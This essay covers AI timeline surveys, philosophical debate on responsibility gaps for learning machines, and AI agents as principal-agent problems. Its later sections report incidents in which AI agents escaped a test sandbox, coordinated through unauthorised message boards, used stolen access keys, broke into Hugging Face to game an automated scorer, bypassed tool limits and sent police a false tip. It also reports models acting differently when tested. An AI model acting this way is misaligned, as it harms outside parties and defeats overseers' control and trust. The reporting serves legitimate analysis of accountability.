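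A broader panel expects slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms about 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a higher bar than Google DeepMind's definition, which requires only the ability of a median human.

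The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) rather than 50%, and about 20% by 2039.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The panel also answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of others, so a new survey might well produce earlier dates.

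An older survey shows how much such dates depend on the wording. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second should happen no later than the first. But respondents put it decades later, as they had in two earlier surveys.

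| Year of survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Before answering about all occupations, people also had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well lead people to choose a later date.

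An even smaller change of wording had a large effect. Some researchers named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their average answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers put the same 50% chance 34 years away.

These dates are therefore weak evidence of when AI will surpass people. The change between surveys is better evidence because the wording stayed almost the same. Both dates became much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), only 15% of the people contacted replied, though most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

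Researchers in the survey also estimated how quickly machines would improve once they could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. So in 2023, AI researchers mostly expected superintelligence to follow eventually, but not suddenly.

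### What the public expects

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will match people at every intellectual task. But 61% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence.

The two figures add up to 125%, so at least 25% of respondents must have called both statements likely. The two are compatible, because AI could match people without surpassing them. But 63% also thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it, which is harder to reconcile with the second statement. At least 24% must have called both of these likely.

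Some of them may have been unsure. A person who sees an even chance of AI surpassing humans can reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely". People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and a majority agreed with all five that Android Central lists, from AI helping to cure cancer to AI destroying humanity. The statements gave no date and did not define intelligence. The poll is good evidence that many Americans take the possibility of very capable AI seriously, but it cannot show how many expect AI to surpass humans.

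Most Americans expect AI to become very capable, but the public expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

### The doubters' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, a company cannot use a new AI model for important work until it has learned where the model fails and adjusted its procedures.

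Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most real-world tasks, as it does at chess. For example, chance may limit how accurately any forecaster, however intelligent, can predict elections. They expect people to remain in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, when AI causes harm, a person could usually have prevented it, and ordinary negligence law will cover most cases.

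The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the methods behind today's AI, calls 50% success a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that METR's graph covers only software. He has long argued that making neural networks larger will not be enough, and he attributes much of the recent progress to conventional software that companies have added to them, such as programs that run and check code.

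The evidence from 2026 supports the doubters on reliability. Leading models still make mistakes on easy questions, and agents do much worse on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

The year's results count against the idea that progress would stall. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, and AI can now do things in research mathematics, as in chess, that the best humans have not managed. According to Zvi, OpenAI's October results came from one model, mostly working from a single prompt, so Marcus would have weaker grounds for crediting the added software. Crediting the software would also make little difference to whether AI surpasses humans, since a neural network combined with a proof checker is still a machine.

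One year is too short to tell whether AI will take decades to spread. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but unlike hospitals or law firms, these researchers build the systems, get them first and can repair them when they fail.

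## If no one can predict what a machine will do, is no one to blame for it?

Tests can show that an AI system will sometimes fail, but not how it will fail next. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some of the harm done by unpredictable machines is therefore nobody's fault. He gave the problem its name, and much of the later debate starts from his argument.

Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis that keep learning from their journeys. The cars have learned that when a lorry ahead brakes hard, swerving into the bus lane gives passengers a smoother ride than braking. No engineer wrote this rule or knows about it. It has never caused an accident, because the bus lane has always been empty. One evening a cyclist is in the bus lane, but the low sun blinds one car's camera, and the car swerves and kills her.

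Matthias's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could control and foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning cannot control or foresee its particular actions.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine itself.
4. So when such a machine does harm because of something it has learned, we cannot fairly blame anyone.

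Matthias spends most of his paper on the second premise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has unwritten instructions. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, we blame them, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Dividing blame this way only works if the manufacturer knows how the product will behave, which is difficult if the product keeps changing after the sale.

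A programmer who writes software line by line can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights, and its makers can find out what it will do only by testing it. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, the test results go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by making them. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait.

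Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harm that nobody is responsible for. He says little about why we cannot blame the machine.

### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine is to blame.

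The programmer is to blame if the design was negligent. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. The more a machine makes its own decisions, the less its programmers determine what it does. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies already hold an officer responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that this is fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable, but thinks it is unfair when the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for decisions he or she did not control. He also argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that it is hard to imagine a machine suffering.

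Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin". He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the radio links. A pilot who approves an attack may also be relying on an AI system to tell friend from enemy.

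Matthias's argument depends on machines being unpredictable, while Sparrow's depends on machines making their own choices. The taxi is unpredictable, but it did not choose its own aims, because the company had trained it to provide a smooth ride. By Sparrow's reasoning, it is more like an artillery shell than a soldier, so the company that sent it out could be responsible for what it did.

Even when someone freely chooses to do harm, others may also be to blame. If a nightclub hires a bouncer it knows to be violent and he breaks a customer's jaw, he is to blame for the punch, and the club is to blame for hiring him.

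### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child runs into the road. We still blame him, because he could have chosen not to drink or not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, which means blaming someone for an outcome they could not control at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice they could control.

Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy, who is to blame for the same reason. They use tracing to argue, against Matthias and Sparrow, that people can be responsible for what an AI system does even if they could not control it at the time. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be answerable for them, and thought nobody was responsible when they killed civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to disagree and hold the officer who armed the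 child responsible.

Nobody could have stopped the taxi in the half-second before it swerved, but the company chose to let its cars keep learning on public roads without checking what they had learned. It could have switched off the learning and tested each new version of the software before releasing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the manager of a car company, or the head of a road safety agency, can be culpable for knowingly allowing a car on the road when nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They consider it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

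Matthias partly anticipated this reply. In a footnote he accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The point is less different than he suggests, because if the company was wrong to release the taxi, it is at least partly to blame for the cyclist's death.

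Tracing does not work when the earlier choice was not wrong. Driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. But suppose the company had tested every version of its software, and its taxis killed a quarter as many people per mile as human drivers do. Releasing them might then have been right. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, doubts that deciding to take a risk is enough to make someone morally responsible if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless.

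Lauwaert and Oimann take a stricter view, on which people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs. This is too strict, because it would blame a sober, careful driver for accidents that no driver could have avoided, since she also knows that she might kill someone. Lauwaert and Oimann also consider the user the most obvious culprit, including the occupant of a self-driving car. Their argument applies better to the company, because a passenger in a self-driving taxi knows much less about the car than the company does and cannot test it.

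Even when someone made a bad choice, their blame may seem too small for a death. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that large teams build sophisticated robots and that no one member controls the result. He also thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. An engineer who missed one test because of a deadline may deserve some criticism, but much less than someone who ran the cyclist over while drunk.

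### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The company could not know that one of its taxis would kill this cyclist on this evening, but it could know that its taxis would probably kill someone. Suppose the fleet drives a billion miles a year, and tests suggest one fatal crash for every 250 million miles. The company should then expect about four fatal crashes a year. If the crashes are independent, the chance of at least one is

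1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 98%.

Matthias argues that statistics do not help to decide who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right that we cannot predict a particular accident from statistics. But a blasting crew cannot predict where a particular stone will land either, and that does not excuse it from taking precautions.

Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar point about AI. Users cannot predict each decision a self-driving car makes, but they can foresee that it might hit a cyclist or drive into a group of people. If they did not think of this, they should have. Kiener is less sure that knowing driverless cars "sometimes hit people" is enough.

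The answer depends on how one describes the accident. The company could certainly have foreseen that something would go wrong, but that description is too general to suggest any particular precaution. It probably could not have foreseen that a taxi would swerve into a bus lane behind a braking lorry while the sun was low, and judging it by that description would demand more than any engineer could know. It is more useful to ask whether the company could have foreseen that a car might hit a cyclist in poor light. It could have, and it would then have known what to test.

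The same approach works for another of Matthias's examples. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then injures a small child while running around the apartment. Its manufacturer may not have foreseen the galloping, but any manufacturer of a moving toy should expect the toy to run into children sometimes.

This reply fails when nobody had reason to consider that kind of harm. Suppose the taxis learn that waiting together at a certain junction keeps other roads clear for their own journeys. The queue delays an ambulance, and a patient dies. A company could have tested its cars thoroughly for collisions without looking for this. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that unforeseeable consequences may leave a responsibility gap. Such cases should become more common as machines find more ways to reach their goals, particularly if they are more capable than their makers.

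### Does every death call for blame?

If the company took every reasonable precaution and the cyclist still died, Matthias would be right that nobody was to blame. But this isn't obviously a problem, because people also die in accidents that involve no AI and are nobody's fault.

Matthias himself describes a loss for which he says nobody is responsible. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to steer itself and also falls into a hole. If the first loss is acceptable without anyone to blame, the second may be too. A responsibility gap requires harm that calls for blame, and Matthias's three premises do not show that the second loss does.

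Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges and buildings, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems on similar terms, as long as the systems reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person to a minimum, and fail as rarely as the technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have established standards for bridges but not for machines whose behaviour changes with experience. Setting the limit at what the technology allows could also leave the decision to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did everything anyone could expect of them. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence but have moved away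 from this, partly because those opinions may serve the profession rather than the public.

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think there is no responsibility gap, because harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the debate should instead be about the "control gap", which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk acceptable. This change is useful because engineers can measure how well a taxi avoids cyclists and improve it before anyone dies. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the disagreement about reasonable care remains.

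In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but doubts that they matter much. He argues that companies would still have a reason to prevent harm, because a manufacturer whose negligence leads to harm is blameworthy however autonomous its machine is. The taxi company therefore still has a reason to be careful, since it escapes blame only if it was not negligent.

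Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a dispute about words, since Königs could stop calling blameless accidents "gaps". Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous robot breaks the causal link to its manufacturer, so the manufacturer would not be blameworthy even if it had been negligent. But he means robots with something like free will, and he says nobody has built one yet. His argument therefore does not excuse the taxi company, which caused the death at least in the sense of putting the car on the road.

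Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He divides responsibility into several parts and argues that people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour. The company could train its taxis not to swerve into bus lanes, which might protect other cyclists. But this is closer to repairing the car than to blaming it, because the car does not understand that it did anything wrong.

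Other kinds of responsibility can be missing besides blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and what they call active responsibility, which is a duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. All four gaps could arise with the taxis.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
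| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what they did and why | The engineers cannot tell the cyclist's family why the car swerved |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to the public | The city licensed the taxis but cannot inspect the software |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm and able to fulfil it | The engineers think only about giving passengers a smooth ride |

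Even if Königs is right about culpability, the other three gaps can do harm. The family may accept that nobody deserves punishment and still want an explanation. Engineers who do not think safety is their job make the next accident more likely.

### The desire to punish someone

Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He cites experiments and anthropological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer and want the punishment to fit the offence. He argues that robots will cause more harm as they become more common, but that often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment. He considers compensation a smaller problem because victims could be paid through strict liability or public insurance.

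Danaher admits that someone who believes in deserved punishment has no reason to complain about this, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone and nobody deserves it. They might punish a scapegoat, such as an engineer who did nothing seriously wrong. They might also lose trust in the law and retaliate themselves. There is some sign of this already in Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

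Danaher also sees an opportunity for people who oppose retribution. If the public gets used to harm without a culprit, it may become more willing to treat crime as something to prevent rather than avenge. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and tries to debunk the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. But people can strongly desire revenge even after a philosopher has shown that the desire is unjustified, so Danaher's practical worry would remain.

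Lauwaert and Oimann think society can serve much of the purpose of punishment in other ways. One purpose is to prevent further harm, which a programmer can sometimes do by correcting the system. Another is to affirm that the victim's life mattered, which a funeral also does. Their argument is more convincing for a single accident than for a whole industry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people have less reason to be careful if they can regularly avoid blame.

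### Taking responsibility voluntarily

If nobody is to blame for what a machine does, perhaps someone can agree to take the blame. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a president or general should accept responsibility in advance for everything an army's autonomous robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without knowing what the robots will do. In return, the person gets the prestige of high office and praise for anything the robots do well.

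The taxi company's chief executive could sign a similar agreement before the first car went into service. She would then have a strong reason to find out how the cars behave. If no executive were willing to sign, the cars would stay off the road. Champagne and Tonkens admit that the mechanism resembles scapegoating, since the person blamed need not have caused the harm. They argue that consent makes it fair, and compare the person who signs to a ship's captain, who accepts responsibility for the crew's actions as part of the job.

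Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who agrees to pay her son's fine for burglary does not become guilty of the burglary. If the executive signed carelessly, she is at fault for her own carelessness. If she checked everything a reasonable person would, punishing her would hold her to her promise, but it is doubtful that she would deserve it.

Danaher gives the real example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops committed war crimes in the Philippines during the Second World War. The victors tried and executed him, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people consider this unjust, even though he was in command. Danaher adds that harsh rules for executives could delay machines that save lives, and would be difficult to apply to software written by loose networks of people with nobody in charge.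 Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons, but such networks don't have one.

Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal and suggests a more modest one. He thinks people can take on a duty to explain their part in harm done by AI, even after the harm has happened. He calls this duty answerability. The chief executive could meet the cyclist's family, explain why the company let its cars keep learning, and tell them what it will change. She could do this sincerely without pretending to be guilty.

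Answerability is more plausible than accepting guilt in advance, but it gives the family less. If nobody understands why the car swerved, the executive will not be able to explain much. A company that really was negligent might also prefer a sympathetic conversation to an admission of fault, so answerability should not replace an investigation. Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for medical AI systems whose reasoning doctors cannot inspect. They want the people involved to voluntarily take some moral responsibility, even for things they are not strictly to blame for.

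A voluntary system is weak because people can decline. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that the designers of autonomous systems ought to take responsibility, because they are "morally entangled" with what they make. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will usually feel that he owes the parents something, and we would think less of him if he drove on as if he had merely seen the accident. The taxi's designers could have a similar duty to the cyclist's family. It is harder to say how far this duty extends, for example whether it covers an engineer who worked on the camera for a month and then left the company.

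All these proposals apply after a gap has appeared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design systems so that fewer gaps arise. They want at least one person involved in designing or using each system to understand what it can and cannot do, and to know that others may hold them responsible for it. At the taxi company, this could be an engineer who reviews what the cars have learned before each update and can block the update. If that engineer could have found the swerve but did not bother to look, the cyclist's death would be a case of ordinary negligence.

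## Are the makers excused when the machine is more capable than they are?

Even a careful engineer may miss a danger in a machine more capable than its makers. This excuses the makers only if they also had no way to check the machine's work or stop it in time, and had a good enough reason to build it anyway.

### Predicting a machine and controlling it

A machine can be unpredictable without being out of control. The programmers of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could play as well as the program. But they can check that it follows the rules, and they can switch it off.

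People can also control a machine's results without understanding them. Suppose an AI system designs a drug and no chemist can explain how it works. The company can still test the drug against a placebo in volunteers, and withdraw it if patients fall ill. If the company skips the trial and patients die, it can't be excused on the grounds that its staff didn't understand the chemistry, because a trial would have exposed the danger anyway.

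An AI agent is harder to test than a drug because, unlike a drug, it may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can try a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Contrary to what one might expect, models that reasoned a lot about how their graders worked heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Anthropic has a related worry about monitoring. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may have a better understanding of its oversight than its researchers believe.

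To stop a machine, people have to notice the problem in time and find every copy. In July 2026 OpenAI began shutting down a family of research models. By July 23 staff reported that they had stopped all of them, but six days later they found another version still running, as OpenAI admits in a technical report. Those models were not trying to hide, but a more capable system might.

### Acting through someone who knows more

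Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more. A homeowner who hires a roofer cannot be sure beforehand that he is competent, and afterwards she cannot easily see whether he replaced the rotten beams or just tiled over them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls these difficulties by their usual names, hidden information and hidden action.

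The homeowner has some protection. She can hold back part of the payment until an inspector approves the roof, visit the site while the roofer is working, or sue him. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that measures like these work poorly on AI agents.

Payment gives a roofer a reason to do good work, but an AI agent does not need money. A developer could train it to want money, but it would then have interests that could conflict with the user's. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and a bonus will not help a customer service agent answer a question it cannot handle. This was a fair description in early 2025, when OpenAI had just released its first agent, which could order groceries and book flights. It fits some of the incidents of 2026 less well, because those agents were highly competent and went to extremes to pass a test. Developers also influence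 an agent more directly than any employer influences an employee, because they decide which behaviour to reward in training, but they sometimes reward the wrong behaviour.

Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work fast and in large numbers. If a person has to approve every action, there is little point in using an agent. Companies can use other AI systems as monitors, but Kolt warns that these may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage if people have come to rely on the monitors.

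The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, requires agents to interpret instructions reasonably and to tell the person they represent about important facts. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. A human agent who was unsure could ask, and would have to report anything the user would want to know. But researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so it is hard to tell when the agent has withheld something.

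If the roofer hides the rotten beams, we blame him rather than the homeowner, because she took sensible steps and he deceived her. A company that uses an AI agent knows it has weaker protection than the homeowner, so it has reason to be more careful about what it delegates. Kolt's argument therefore weakens the company's excuse.

Kolt's remedy includes making sure that people can always identify a responsible human principal. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, objects that this assumes a human is really in control, and that naming someone does not help if no human took a meaningful part in the decision. He is right that naming someone does not give them control. But whoever decided to start the machine can be at fault for doing so, even if nobody took part in the machine's decision.

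### A surgeon, a grown child and a tiger

People already deal with others who are more skilled, more independent or stronger than they are. Three such cases suggest different answers about who is to blame.

A patient cannot judge whether a surgeon is cutting in the right place. If the surgeon carelessly cuts an artery, we blame the surgeon and not the patient, who had good reason to trust someone with years of training and a licence. The user of an AI system may have a similar excuse if she had good reason to trust the company that sold it. The company does not have that excuse, because it vouches for the system, as a medical school vouches for its graduates. Experienced surgeons can examine a student, but people may be unable to examine a superintelligence. Other AI systems could examine it, but the company would then need a reason to trust those systems.

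Sparrow compared programmers to parents, whom we do not usually blame for what their children do after leaving home. If a 30-year-old robs a bank, we blame him, because he understands that robbery is wrong and could have decided against it. His parents had only limited influence over his character and have no right to lock him up. An AI developer has much more power, because it selects the training data, decides what to reward, and can retrain or delete the model. And we do blame parents who praised their son for shoplifting. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means, such as copying the program they were supposed to recreate.

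A tiger is stronger than its keeper, who cannot predict when it will attack. If it escapes through a weak fence and mauls a neighbour, we blame the keeper. The tiger's strength does not excuse him, because it is why he needed a strong fence. In common-law countries he generally has to pay for the harm even if the fence was good, because he brought the danger into the neighbourhood.

Most of this applies to AI developers. They choose to create something dangerous, they know roughly what it could do, and other people bear part of the risk. But zookeepers know how high a tiger can jump, and they don't have to worry that it will look for flaws in the lock. An AI agent may find a weakness that no engineer knew about, so its developers cannot be sure that any safeguard will contain it. They also have to monitor the agent, and if that doesn't work either, they have to ask whether they should keep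 it at all.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. The agents were working on a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit security flaws. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

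The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the May 15 incident, which appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service. Others find it, and the service becomes an unauthorised message board. |
| May 15 | An internal model looking for financial data uses other people's access keys, which it found online. OpenAI discovers this ten days later. |
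| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents going online without permission. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board and the hacking test. They advise that the test does not have to stop. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it, and closes the weaknesses it knows about. |
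| July 7 | The hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents get online again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19–21 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public. |

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on other services. Axios reported that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and there are no reports of physical injuries.

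Hugging Face had no part in the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft that falls on bystanders during a test flight. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

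OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on August 26. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which admits that OpenAI had an opportunity to act. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post, says they "should have", which comes close to admitting fault. The post adds that the incident should never have occurred.

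OpenAI also accepted that it had left these tests without protections it used elsewhere. It already had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. Still, the decision to leave monitoring off is hard to defend, because OpenAI could have monitored the model while letting it try to hack, which the test required. It now requires this kind of monitoring for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

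OpenAI has not explained its most important decision, to let the test continue on June 27. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

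These omissions make it hard to judge individual employees. The staff on call in June may have made a poor decision with good information, or may not have known what another team had seen in May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that the message board existed. But the company had the information and was responsible for getting it to the people who needed it.

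### Was the break-in foreseeable?

OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. It had isolated the test environment partly to prevent unauthorised internet access, so it knew that agents might try to get out. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) points out that researchers had been giving warnings for years. By the end of May, OpenAI staff had seen agents go online without permission and learned that a model had used other people's access keys. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity on an internal service to a hacking test, and by July 5 they had evidence that someone had taken over the service. An attack on an outside company was a plausible next step. California's attorney general makes a similar argument in a lawsuit, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

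The details were much harder to foresee. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had no particular reason to expect that Hugging Face would be the victim. Their motive was also unexpected. OpenAI first thought they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test answers. But METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack, which was pointless because the scorer OpenAI actually used did not check how they had found the answers.

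In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is a fair description of the details, but OpenAI did not need to foresee them to prevent the break-in. After the earlier incidents, it could have kept the tests switched off until someone understood how the agents were communicating and had turned on the monitoring.

OpenAI repaired the service before resuming the tests, which counts in its favour. But it fixed only the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents were online again within about a day. The agents' skill at finding unknown flaws is a reasonable excuse for missing the flaw in their containment, but not for leaving them unwatched, particularly after the earlier escapes.

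### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic's problems in the same months show that an AI agent needs little capability to do something its makers did not intend. In October the company described four kinds of unintended action in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted real forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

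On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic did not discover it for 72 days, until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

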